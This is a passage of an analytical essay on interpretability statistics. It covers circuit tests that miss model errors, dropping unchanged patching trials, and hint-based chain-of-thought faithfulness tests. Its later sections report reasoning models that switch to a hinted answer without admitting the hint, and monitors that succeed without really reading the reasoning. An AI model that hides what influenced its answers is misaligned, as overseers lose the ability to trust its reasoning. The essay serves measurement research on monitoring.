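Each prompt had only two possible names, so guessing at random would have reproduced half of the model's errors. The manual circuit reproduced 15.2 per cent of them and gave the right name in the rest, so it is a poor explanation of why the model makes these errors.

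Zhang and colleagues then searched the attention heads left out of the manual circuit for the missing cause of these errors. Each of the 3,574 possible additions was one head at one position in the sentence. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors, and it penalised large circuits and any loss of more than half a percentage point in agreement on correct answers. The final circuit had 63 additions.

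On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors. The original circuit reproduced 32 of them (14.2 per cent) and the extended circuit reproduced 169 (75.1 per cent), while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. On a further 5,200 prompts, that agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the limit they had set. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors. Pushing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20 per cent. The improvement therefore depended on which heads they added.

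Much of it came from heads that read the object in the sentence. In the original circuit, some heads copy a name to the output, and others steer those copying heads away from the repeated name. The added heads let information about the object interfere with the steering. In one example, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model answers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced and replaced the information from the object's position with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. This restored the right name in 107 of them. When they held the steering signal fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, which means that much of the object's influence passes through that signal.

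### How far filtering is to blame

Wang and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, so a correctness filter is unlikely to explain why the manual circuit misses the model's errors. The errors were too rare to affect the average much. The manual circuit agrees with the model on 99.5 per cent of correct answers and just under 99 per cent of all answers, so a researcher who included the errors but reported only the overall figure would have seen almost nothing wrong.

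Including errors doesn't solve the problem, even when they are common. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma wrongly answered 430 of the 1,119 questions used to find the circuit. On new questions, a circuit with 1 per cent of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 54.4 per cent of its errors. On the Mary and John task, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in one automated search. Agreement with the model rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent on errors but fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent on correct answers.

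Errors may also be harder to reproduce because the model tends to prefer its wrong answers only narrowly. A slight disturbance can reverse a narrow preference, whether the answer is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer for which the model's top two options were about equally far apart. For a small circuit in the model Llama on the science questions, agreement on correct answers dropped from 80.0 per cent overall to 46.7 per cent in the matched sample, which was lower than the 54.9 per cent agreement on errors.

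Close calls explain much less on the Mary and John task, where large differences remained for every circuit in the table. On the easier science questions, Gemma's moderate-sized circuits still had differences of 15 to 21 points after matching. But one circuit for the Python documentation task reproduced 69.4 per cent of errors and 65.6 per cent of correct answers. The results also depend on the method of switching off the rest of the network. When Zhang and colleagues used values from a different prompt instead of averages, the manual circuit's agreement on errors rose from 15.2 to 40.6 per cent, while its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2 per cent.

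None of these experiments compared a circuit found using only correct answers with one found using every answer, so they don't measure the effect of filtering. But they show that a circuit can pass a test on correct answers while missing most errors. A study that drops errors from its test set can't detect this.

### Scoring errors instead of dropping them

Researchers can often keep the prompts the model got wrong by changing what they measure. Zhang and colleagues scored each circuit against the model's own answer, right or wrong, and a patching study can do the same. If the model places the Colosseum in Athens, the researcher can measure the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Athens" (the first minus the second). In the study of paired items, a wrong answer before the patch causes ambiguity only if it matches what one of the mechanisms predicts, so a researcher could drop just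 those prompts and keep the other errors.

Errors can still be hard to interpret. In the arithmetic study, models complied on 38 to 51 per cent of the problems they had originally failed to solve. They may have worked through the edited steps properly or reached the new answer by luck, and Pan and Pan acknowledge that luck would inflate the compliance rate for all problems. A researcher who wants to describe how a model carries out a correct calculation therefore has good reason to leave such cases out. GLM-5.3's compliance rate of 58.1 per cent is right for the problems it can solve but too high for the whole set, nearly half of which it gets wrong.

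The filter is harder to defend when a study compares models, because each model is scored on a different set of problems. In a simulation by Pan and Pan, one model relied on its reasoning 45 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. After filtering, their scores were 50.4 and 30.8 per cent, which reversed the ranking. This reversal required the extreme assumption that reasoning without a shortcut leads to a correct answer only once in 1,000 attempts. When they assumed one success in ten, only three of the 39,999 combinations they tried produced a reversal.

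In the real results, keeping only solved problems also reversed the order of two models. Over all problems, DeepSeek-v4-pro complied more often than GLM-5.3, by 55.5 to 50.7 per cent. Over solved problems, GLM-5.3 complied slightly more often, by 58.1 to 57.9 per cent. With only 200 problems for DeepSeek-v4-pro, neither difference is large enough to establish which model complies more often.

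## Dropping trials in which the intervention changed nothing

When a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the trial matches none of the competing mechanisms. Dropping these trials reduces the total but not the number of matches, so within one experiment the share of trials matching each mechanism rises by the same factor. That factor depends on the fraction of trials dropped, which can differ between experiments, so dropping them can reverse which of two experiments has the higher share.

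### Shares within one experiment

Suppose a study runs N trials, the patch changes the answer in a fraction *a* of them, and m trials match mechanism *k*. If no unaffected trial counts as a match, all m matches are among the affected trials, so:

all-trial share of *k* = m / N

affected-trial share of *k* = m / (*a* × N) = all-trial share of *k* / *a*

Excluding the trials divides every mechanism's share by the same *a*, so the ratio between any two shares stays the same. In the invented study of 20-pair lists, the positional mechanism had 30 per cent of all trials and the lexical mechanism had 20 per cent. Among trials with a new, readable answer, their shares were 42.9 and 28.6 per cent. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, but the difference grows from 10 to 14.3 percentage points, so the size of a mechanism's lead in points still depends on the denominator.

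Dropping the unchanged trials can greatly change a mechanism's share. A mechanism that matches 10 per cent of all trials matches 20 per cent of the affected trials if the patch changes half the answers, and 50 per cent if it changes a fifth of them.

The result does not hold if a mechanism sometimes predicts the answer the model was already giving. When that mechanism drives such a trial, the intervention appears to have changed nothing, and dropping the trial removes a match from that mechanism only. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this by building inputs on which none of their three mechanisms predicts the original answer.

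### Comparing experiments

Suppose a researcher runs 100 patching trials at each of two sites in a model and counts how often the new answer matches what a mechanism P predicts.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the answer changed | 90 | 20 |
| Trials that matched P | 45 | 16 |
| All-trial share of P | 45% | 16% |
| Affected-trial share of P | 50% | 80% |

P's share is higher at site A among all trials, but higher at site B among trials where the answer changed. The order reverses because site A has 2.8 times as many matches as site B but 4.5 times as many changed answers.

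Site A is the better site to patch for making the model give P's answer. The 80 per cent is useful for describing site B's new answers, but it covers only 20 inputs. Even if the researcher used the same 100 inputs at both sites, the two patches would have only 10 to 20 affected inputs in common, so comparing 50 with 80 per cent mostly means comparing different inputs.

Averaging the affected-trial shares across sites can also change the ratio between mechanisms. Suppose that all the other changed answers match a second mechanism, L, which gives it 45 matches at site A and 4 at site B. Over both sites, P has 61 matches and L has 49. But P's average share is 65 per cent and L's is 35 per cent, a much wider gap, because each affected trial at site B counts 4.5 times as much in the average as one at site A.

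A reversal of this kind can be calculated from the results in *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026). Xun trained language models on artificial systems of linked variables, called worlds, and asked them to predict one variable, Y, after an intervention set another, X. In all 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y. A world was a hit if the slope of the model's predictions against X was above 0.05, reversed if it was below −0.05, and flat otherwise, meaning that changing X barely changed the output. Xun kept flat worlds in the denominator, but the last column below leaves them out.

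| Model size and records supplied | Hit | Flat | Reversed | Hits, all worlds | Hits, flat worlds dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.7 million parameters, interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 82% | 91% |
| 25.7 million parameters, interventions and passive observations | 18 | 13 | 19 | 36% | 49% |
| 0.93 billion parameters, interventions only | 14 | 33 | 3 | 28% | 82% |

The large model gets fewer hits than the small model with mixed records over all worlds, but it appears far better once the flat worlds, where the intervention changed nothing, are dropped. The measured difference between the two models that saw only interventions also shrinks, from 54 points to 9.

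The large model's worlds were labelled flat partly because the same cut-off was used for both models. Its average response was less than a quarter the size of the small model's, so many of its slopes fell below 0.05. A cut-off adjusted to each model's typical response would have labelled fewer of its worlds flat. When the readout is continuous, the number of trials counted as unaffected always depends partly on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

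### Three answers from 200 trials

Inputs within one experiment can differ as much as two sites do. Suppose a researcher patches one site on 100 easy inputs and 100 hard ones, and every changed answer matches either P or L.

| Inputs | Trials | Answer changed | Matched P | Matched L | P's share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Hard | 100 | 80 | 24 | 56 | 30% |
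| All | 200 | 100 | 42 | 58 | 42% |

At least three percentages could be reported for P, and each answers a different question:

- **21 per cent (42 of 200).** If someone patches an input drawn at random from this set, how often does the model give P's answer?
- **42 per cent (42 of 100).** When the patch produces a new answer, how often is it P's?
- **60 per cent.** How often would the answer be P's if the patch had changed every answer, and the unaffected inputs of each type had divided between P and L as the affected ones did? P would then account for 90 of the easy inputs and 30 of the hard ones, or 120 of 200.

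The corresponding figures for L are 29, 58 and 40 per cent. L leads on the first two measures, as the ratio result requires, but P leads on the third. The ranking changes because L does well on hard inputs, which make up four-fifths of the affected trials but only half of the full set.

The 42 per cent is the proportion of inputs on which the model uses P only if the unaffected inputs, taken together, have the same mix of mechanisms as the affected ones. The 60 per cent assumes that the mix is the same within each type of input. That assumption looks weaker, but the trials can't test it either. The patch may have had no effect on 80 of the easy inputs because the model handles those inputs differently. If the model used P on only half of them instead of nine-tenths, P's total share would fall to 44 per cent and L would lead again. If we assume only that the model uses either P or L in each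 trial, P's share could be anything from 21 to 71 per cent.

If the patched site is not used in the unaffected trials, there is no hidden mix to estimate. The 60 per cent would describe nothing real, and 21 per cent would be the natural figure to report. The choice of figure therefore depends on whether a site can be in use on an input where patching it changes nothing.

### Unchanged does not mean unused

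A component can contribute to an answer without deciding it. Depending on how it combines with other components, the direction of the patch can determine whether its contribution shows. Besides the AND arrangement, in which the behaviour needs both of two components, Heimersheim and Nanda consider an OR arrangement, in which either one is enough. (Noising copies in an activation from a run without the behaviour, and denoising does the reverse.)

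| Arrangement | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Breaks the behaviour | Changes nothing |
| OR | Changes nothing, because the other component still works | Restores the behaviour |

Suppose a model uses an AND arrangement on 60 inputs and an OR arrangement on 40. Noising one component changes the answer on the first 60, and denoising it changes the answer on the other 40. If one researcher only noises the component, another only denoises it, and both drop the trials where the answer didn't change, they will keep entirely different inputs, even though the component is part of the mechanism on all 100.

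Real networks have a looser version of the OR arrangement. When a researcher disables some attention heads, backup heads that normally do little make up part of the lost contribution, about 70 per cent of it in a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit difference, bringing it to 2. Without a backup, removing the head would lower the difference to −1 and change the answer. With 70 per cent compensation, the difference falls only to 1.1 and the answer stays the same. A continuous measure would still show the loss of 0.9, but a rule that excludes trials with unchanged answers would discard this one.

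Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effects of each head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts from the task about Mary and John. They paired each prompt with a comparison prompt containing three different names, so that no name repeats. The noising effect is the resulting fall in the logit difference, the denoising effect is the resulting rise, and the interaction is the difference between them:

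interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

L9H9, a head that copies the right name to the output, has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, +2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is only +0.294, which ranks twelfth. A loss of that size changes the answer only if the model originally scored the right name barely above the wrong one. A researcher who noised this head and kept only the trials where the answer changed would mostly be studying trials in which the two names were nearly tied.

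Nine other heads, which detect the repeated name or pass on information about it, show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one ranks that high by denoising effect. They support the heads that choose the name, so restoring one of them while the rest of the network processes the comparison prompt has little effect.

A head's effect also depends on which other heads are active. The noising effect of a backup head, L10H2, rose from +0.05 to +0.31 after the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name. Another, L11H2, lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 when those heads were disabled. However, three of the four labelled backups that most resemble the copying heads had about the same effect in both cases, so a negative interaction doesn't prove that a head takes over when others are disabled.

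Interactions between groups of heads can be even larger. Disabling the 26 heads of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit works and subtract 1.08 when the circuit is disabled. A test of those heads would therefore give opposite results depending on whether the researcher had also disabled the circuit.

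These are averages over all the prompts, so they don't show how many answers each patch changed. They do show that the effect of a patch depends on more than the component. The comparison prompt also matters, even within one model and task. The noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the comparison prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it add up. They added up almost exactly throughout 99 of 129 small networks built from known programs to test interpretability methods. Such networks may therefore make single patches seem to work better than they do in trained models.

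### Competing mechanisms in a real study

These issues arise in the study of paired items by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ran two of them on all ten tasks.

In lists of 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism explained almost all of a small Gemma model's answers when the patch pointed to the start or end of the list, but only about 20 per cent when it pointed to the middle. There, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained much of the rest. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the question asked for the first item of a group, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it asked for the last. The researchers call the remaining answers, which no mechanism predicted, "mixed".

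An appendix table also codes a fourth outcome, "No effect". In its example, the clean text places a rock in box N, and the model must say where the rock is. After the patch, the positional mechanism predicts box Q, the lexical mechanism box A and the reflexive mechanism box C. If the model still answers N, the patch had no effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not say how they handled these trials when calculating the percentages in their plots. The trials may have been too rare to notice, counted in the mixed group, or left out of the denominator.

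At any one position, the ratios between the three mechanisms are the same whether the unchanged trials are excluded or counted in the mixed group. The 20 per cent figure is less secure because it depends on how those trials were counted. Suppose the patch left 30 per cent of the answers in the middle of the list unchanged. If those trials were excluded, the positional mechanism accounts for 20 per cent of affected trials but only 14 per cent of all trials. If they were counted in the mixed group, it accounts for 20 per cent of all trials and 29 per cent of affected trials.

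The main finding, that the positional mechanism weakens in the middle, would hold after either correction. If the plots exclude unaffected trials, the positional shares of all trials could be equal in the middle and at the ends only if the patch changed nearly every answer in the middle but only about a fifth of those at the ends, where the positional signal is strongest. If the mixed group includes unaffected trials, removing them could equalize the shares only if they made up about four-fifths of the trials in the middle, which would leave no trials for the lexical and reflexive matches. Unchanged answers also come from the original question, so they should not cluster near the positional prediction, whereas the mixed answers do.

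This bias could more easily explain smaller differences. When the researchers inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical share fell, and the positional and mixed shares rose slightly. If longer texts also make the patch fail more often, these changes could come partly from how trials unaffected by the patch are handled in the plots.

Another of their analyses does not sort trials. They ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of positions the three mechanisms could point to, and averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to the 20 candidate answers. A patch that shifts these probabilities affects the average even if the top answer stays the same. They then fitted a formula with one term for each mechanism. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. A formula that put all the probability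 on the positional answer scored 0.44, slightly worse than one that spread it evenly over the 20 candidates (0.50).

The mechanisms also act at the same time. When the source text contained a name or answer that was absent from the clean text, the model used the positional mechanism instead, and its answers scattered around the predicted position. The positional signal was probably present in many trials that count as lexical or reflexive matches. A mechanism's share therefore measures how often it determined the answer, which can be much less often than it was active.

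### Dividing by a small effect

Researchers who use a continuous readout also often exclude inputs on which the source and clean runs barely differ. For these inputs, the denominator of the normalised patching score is close to zero, so the score can be enormous or have the wrong sign.

Xun used such a guard in a patching experiment on worlds where the passive observations were misleading. In these worlds X and Y tend to move in opposite directions, because a hidden third variable affects both, even though raising X raises Y. The experiment used only worlds in which the model had got the direction wrong. Xun measured the slope of the model's predictions with the observations present (s_same) and with their values replaced by zeros (s_zero), then copied activations from the second run into the first and measured the slope again (s_patched):

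release ratio = (s_patched − s_same) / (s_zero − s_same)

A ratio of 1 means that the patch changed the slope as much as zeroing the observations did. Xun excluded worlds whose denominator was 0.05 or less. This removes worlds in which zeroing the observations barely changed the slope, but also any in which it greatly lowered the slope, such as a world with a denominator of −0.4.

The three main tests covered 8 of 10, 8 of 9, and 17 of 18 worlds, presumably because the guard removed the others. In the first test, copying all activations at the observation tokens in any of the first four layers gave a ratio of 1.01 to 1.04. In the second test, copying only the eight most promising components gave a ratio of 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.67.

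The guard uses only the two unpatched slopes, so it can't select worlds by how they responded to the patch. But it does narrow the claim to worlds in which removing the observations raised the slope. The effect of that narrowing is hard to bound because a ratio has no fixed limits, and a single excluded world could have had a value of 10 or −10. Dropping two trials in ten can't move a mechanism share by more than 0.2, because a share lies between 0 and 1.

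Four invented trials show how much the choice of summary matters. The full change is the denominator, and the patch's change is the numerator.

| Trial | Full change | Patch's change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.2 |

The four ratios average 1.48, mostly because of trial 3, where the full change was close to zero. A guard like Xun's removes trials 3 and 4 and gives an average of 0.85. A guard that ignores the sign of the full change removes only trial 3 and gives an average of 0.63. Dividing the patch's average change by the average full change gives 1.25, because the negative full change in trial 4 makes the denominator smaller.

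Another option is to fit a straight line through the origin, with the full change x on one axis and the patch's change y on the other, and report its slope:

slope = sum of (x × y) / sum of x²

This equals the average of the individual ratios, weighted by x², which is 0.77 for the four trials. Trial 3 has almost no influence, and trial 4 counts as much as trial 2, so the researcher doesn't need to exclude trial 3 or trial 4.

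In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) used this slope to study how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. The experiments covered 22 models and 3,600 pairs of questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the first answer as yes or no and measured the change in the log-odds of a yes to the second. That change can be positive, negative or close to zero, so individual ratios would have been unusable for many pairs. The slope was close to the expected value in two checks with known answers. An edit that should have reproduced the whole effect gave slopes between 0.996 and 1.011, and one that should have removed it gave slopes between −0.003 and 0.004.

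However, the slope mainly describes inputs with large effects because of the squared weights. It also gives no weight to any input on which the full change is exactly zero, even if the patch changed the output a lot. Plotting the patch's changes before any division would reveal such cases.

### Trials that move the wrong way

A patch can also push the output in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Armstrong's experiments use the difference between a model's activations after a yes and after a no as a direction. Moving the activation along this direction towards yes should make a yes to the second question more likely. In three models without instruction training, a step of fixed size had the opposite effect on 0 to 21 per cent of questions. The range was 14 to 49 per cent in their instruction-tuned counterparts, and the figure was 96 per cent in one other model.

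A rule that drops trials with unchanged answers can hide evidence against the hypothesis. In the landmark example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" was −4 in the clean run. A patch meant to introduce Paris might lower it to −6. The answer is still "Rome", so the rule drops the trial, even though the patch had a strong effect that contradicts the hypothesis. A patch that raised the difference to −2 would support the hypothesis, but the rule would drop that trial too, so only a continuous readout such as the logit difference can distinguish the two cases.

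Averages over all trials can also hide effects in the wrong direction. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes tests of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. On questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the researchers strengthened the vector, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

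In the note's other case, an internal feature seemed important across all prompts of the Mary and John task but was active for only one of the two possible name orders. Here, averaging over all trials makes a strong effect on some prompts look like a moderate effect on all of them. Averaging over only the affected trials would give the right strength but hide how many prompts lack the effect, so readers also need the fraction affected.

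Suppose a patch changes the logit difference by +1 in 60 trials and by −1 in the other 40. The average effect is +0.2. A researcher who keeps only the trials in which the logit difference rose, as predicted, would report +1, five times the actual average. They would report the same +1 if it had risen in only ten trials.

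## Counting only answers that a hint changed

In a patching study, researchers can choose whether to drop trials in which the intervention changed nothing. One widely used safety test drops them by definition. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They keep only the trials in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often its written reasoning cites the hint as an influence. Developers care about the result because they hope to catch bad behaviour by reading models' reasoning.

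Three rates describe the outcome:

influence rate = switches to the hinted answer / all trials with a hint

admission rate = switches with an admission / switches to the hinted answer

undisclosed rate = influence rate × (1 − admission rate)

Papers usually report the admission rate first and call it faithfulness. The best-known figures come from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted the hint in 25 per cent of the answers that the hint had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

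### Why the score leaves out unchanged answers

If a model answers A with and without the hint, the hint may have had no influence, in which case reasoning that doesn't mention the professor would be accurate. Counting that trial as a failure to admit the hint's influence would penalise models for resisting hints. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, therefore evaluated only trials in which the model switched its answer. Another language model judged whether the reasoning indicated that the hint had led to the answer, and a mention of the professor was not enough. R1 met this standard in 59 per cent of its switches. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its reasoning training, met it in 7 per cent.

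As in patching studies, leaving out unchanged answers misses any influence too weak to change the answer. It also hides false admissions, so a model that credited every answer to the professor would have an admission rate of 100 per cent. Chua and Evans checked for false admissions by looking at admissions in all trials. Only 24 per cent of admissions by a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 came with a switched answer, compared with 63 per cent for R1. Gemini's admissions were therefore less reliable, yet its admission rate was higher, at 68 per cent to R1's 59.

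*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. An experiment in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this. The researchers took reasoning that had led a model to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied its opening sentences into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no single sentence responsible for the rise. The written reasoning was helping to produce the answer, but readers could not have learnt from it that the hint, a professor's opinion, was involved. The admission rate measures only whether readers can learn of the hint from the reasoning.

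### A higher score with more undisclosed switches

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with a hint.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the hinted answer | 50 | 400 |
| Switches with an admission | 15 | 200 |
| Admission rate | 30% | 50% |
| Undisclosed switches | 35 | 200 |
| Undisclosed rate | 3.5% | 20% |

Y has the better admission rate, but someone relying on its reasoning would miss almost six times as many swayed answers as someone relying on X's. The two rates are also calculated from different sets of questions, and X switched so few answers that the 95 per cent interval for its rate runs from about 19 to 44 per cent. Counts this small do occur in practice. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), a hint changed the answers of two models on only 100 and 86 of 2,000 questions.

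Chua and Evans report a similar case. With the professor hint, R1 switched answers on 18.7 per cent of the questions where the hint contradicted its original answer, and GPT-4o on 7.0 per cent. R1 admitted the hint in 59 per cent of its switches and GPT-4o in only 2 per cent. But the two models switched without admitting the hint on about the same share of these questions, 7.6 per cent for R1 and 6.8 per cent for GPT-4o.

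A comparison of training methods can mislead in the same way. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a reward for reasoning whose steps matter in their original order. Its admission rate was 34.0 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent for the best of the other training methods. We can't tell from these figures which model made fewer undisclosed switches without also knowing each model's influence rate.

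Young tested 12 open-weight models, including R1, on 498 questions with six types of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning and found admissions in 7,161 of 10,276 switches, or 69.7 per cent. The table covers the four models with the highest influence rates and the four with the lowest. The last column, the product defined above, is approximate because the influence rates cover all six types of hint and the admission rates leave out one that only reordered the options and rarely caused a switch.

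| Model | Influence rate | Admission rate | Undisclosed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 10.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 14.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 24.9% | 60.9% | 9.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 56.9% | 11.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | 16.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 13.5% |

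R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 have nearly the same admission rate, but R1's undisclosed rate is almost twice as high. Qwen3.5-27B has a much higher admission rate than Seed-1.6-Flash, but its undisclosed rate is also slightly higher.

That last comparison depends on the judge. Young also classified the same answers with a keyword search, using a panel of three models for unclear cases. By this method, Qwen3.5-27B admitted the hint in 98.9 per cent of its switches. Its undisclosed rate would then fall to about 0.5 per cent, while Seed-1.6-Flash's would stay near 14 per cent. For the professor hint, the admission rate across all models was 54 per cent by one method and 97 per cent by the other. R1's 74.8 per cent is also far above the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of admission and changes to the model itself could explain the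 difference.

The result also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning or the final response for mentions of the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) ran a keyword search on 10,506 influenced answers. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88 per cent of them, but the final response mentioned it in only 33 per cent.

### Requiring a correct answer without the hint

A stricter design keeps a trial where the answer switched only if the model answered correctly without the hint. Since the hint names a wrong option, every retained trial is a change from right to wrong, which is less likely to come from the model wavering between two guesses.

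Requiring that the hint changed the answer can remove most of the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a model chose the wrong answer endorsed by an expert on 112 of 398 questions, but it had answered only 48 of these correctly without the hint. It got the other 64 wrong even without the hint, and on some of those it may already have preferred the hinted option. Like any filter on correctness, this requirement limits the result to questions the model can answer unaided, and hints may have more influence on the ones it can't.

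Selecting cases in this way can also make monitoring look easier than it is. In the same paper, GPT-5.4 acted as a monitor and correctly classified all 22 cases, half of which were switches. But every switched case ended in the hinted answer, and every other case ended in the correct one. The monitor had been told the correct answer, so it could have got a perfect score without using the reasoning.

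### Switches that would have happened anyway

When a model samples its answers, they can change by chance, so one switch doesn't show that the hint caused it. Suppose a model answers D 30 per cent of the time, whether or not it sees a hint. A researcher who asks once without the hint and once with it will record a switch to D in 21 per cent of pairs (0.7 × 0.3), although the hint did nothing. Young compared the same unhinted run with the runs for all six hints, so a single unusual unhinted answer could create up to six false switches.

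Young reduced this risk by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at every step, but small changes in wording can still change its answer. Chua and Evans, also at temperature 0, added the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" and found that between 1 and 4 per cent of answers changed. For R1, the neutral phrase changed 1.3 per cent of answers and the professor hint 18.7 per cent, so chance explains little of the switching with that hint. For the reasoning version of Gemini, the neutral phrase changed 1.4 per cent and the weakest hint 2.2 per cent, so a substantial part of the switching with that hint could be chance.

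Switches to options that the hint didn't name can help to estimate how many switches to the hinted answer happened by chance. Suppose every question has four options and the hint names a wrong one at random. Besides its 50 switches to the hinted answer, model X switches to one of the two remaining options on 20 questions. If chance switches are spread evenly across the options, about 10 of the 50 happened by chance and the hint caused the other 40. X's admission rate then rises from 15 of 50 (30 per cent) to 15 of 40 (37.5 per cent) if none of the 10 came with an admission, and falls to 5 of 40 (12.5 per cent) if all 10 did. The estimate would remove too many switches if the hint made the model's answers less stable and so caused some of the switches to the remaining options.

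Chance affects the admission rate most for models that hints rarely sway. Removing 10 switches without admissions from model Y's total would raise its admission rate only from 50 to 51 per cent.

Repeated sampling gives a more direct estimate for each question. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a user suggested a medical code that the model never produced in 20 runs without the suggestion, at each of three settings. A result of 0 in 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, but it is much stronger evidence than a single run. Admissions also varied between runs on the same question, with some returning to the suggestion repeatedly and others referring to it much less.

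Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of giving the hinted answer with or without the hint, about 7 per cent of questions would still pass this threshold by chance.

Repeated runs can show what fraction of the hinted answers the hint caused, but not which ones. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, build this fraction into their score, following Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). For one question, let p₁ be the fraction of runs with the hint that give the hinted answer, and p₀ the same fraction without the hint. A monitor reads only the reasoning, and f is the fraction of the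 hinted answers in the runs with the hint that it flags as influenced. Then:

total effect = p₁ − p₀

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

corrected detection rate = min(1, f / attributable fraction)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The total effect is 0.4, and the attributable fraction is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the hint caused about 40 of the 60 answers. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, the corrected rate is 0.5 divided by two-thirds, or 75 per cent.

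This correction is generous because it assumes that all 30 flags fell on the 40 answers the hint caused. The attributable fraction is also a lower bound. If the hint steered the model away from the hinted answer in some runs, it must have caused more than 40 of the 60 answers. The cap at 1 applies when the monitor flags more answers than the hint is estimated to have caused.

The full score includes the trials that the admission rate leaves out. It multiplies the corrected rate by the geometric mean of two fractions: the fraction of runs without the hint that the monitor doesn't flag, and the same fraction for runs with the hint but a different answer. A monitor that flags every run therefore scores 0.

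Lewis-Lim and colleagues include only questions on which the hint made the hinted answer more frequent. They select these questions using a random 60 per cent of each question's runs and calculate the score from the rest. Otherwise, chance variation in the same runs could both get a question into the sample and exaggerate the hint's apparent effect.

### What the two rates can tell a monitor

The admission rate is the better measure of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, provided that researchers correct it for chance and report false admissions alongside it. It estimates how often a reader would detect the hint's influence when the hint changed the answer. The undisclosed rate can't measure this, because it can be low just because hints rarely work. If a model switched answers on 10 of 1,000 questions and never admitted using the hint, its undisclosed rate would be only 1 per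 cent, but its reasoning would be useless for detecting the hint's influence.

The undisclosed rate is the right one for estimating how many swayed answers a reader would miss. The same change to a model can improve one rate and worsen the other. Suppose further training stops model Y from following the hint on 300 of its 400 switches, including 190 that it would have admitted. It admits 10 of the remaining 100. Its admission rate has fallen from 50 to 10 per cent, but its undisclosed switches have also fallen, from 200 to 90.

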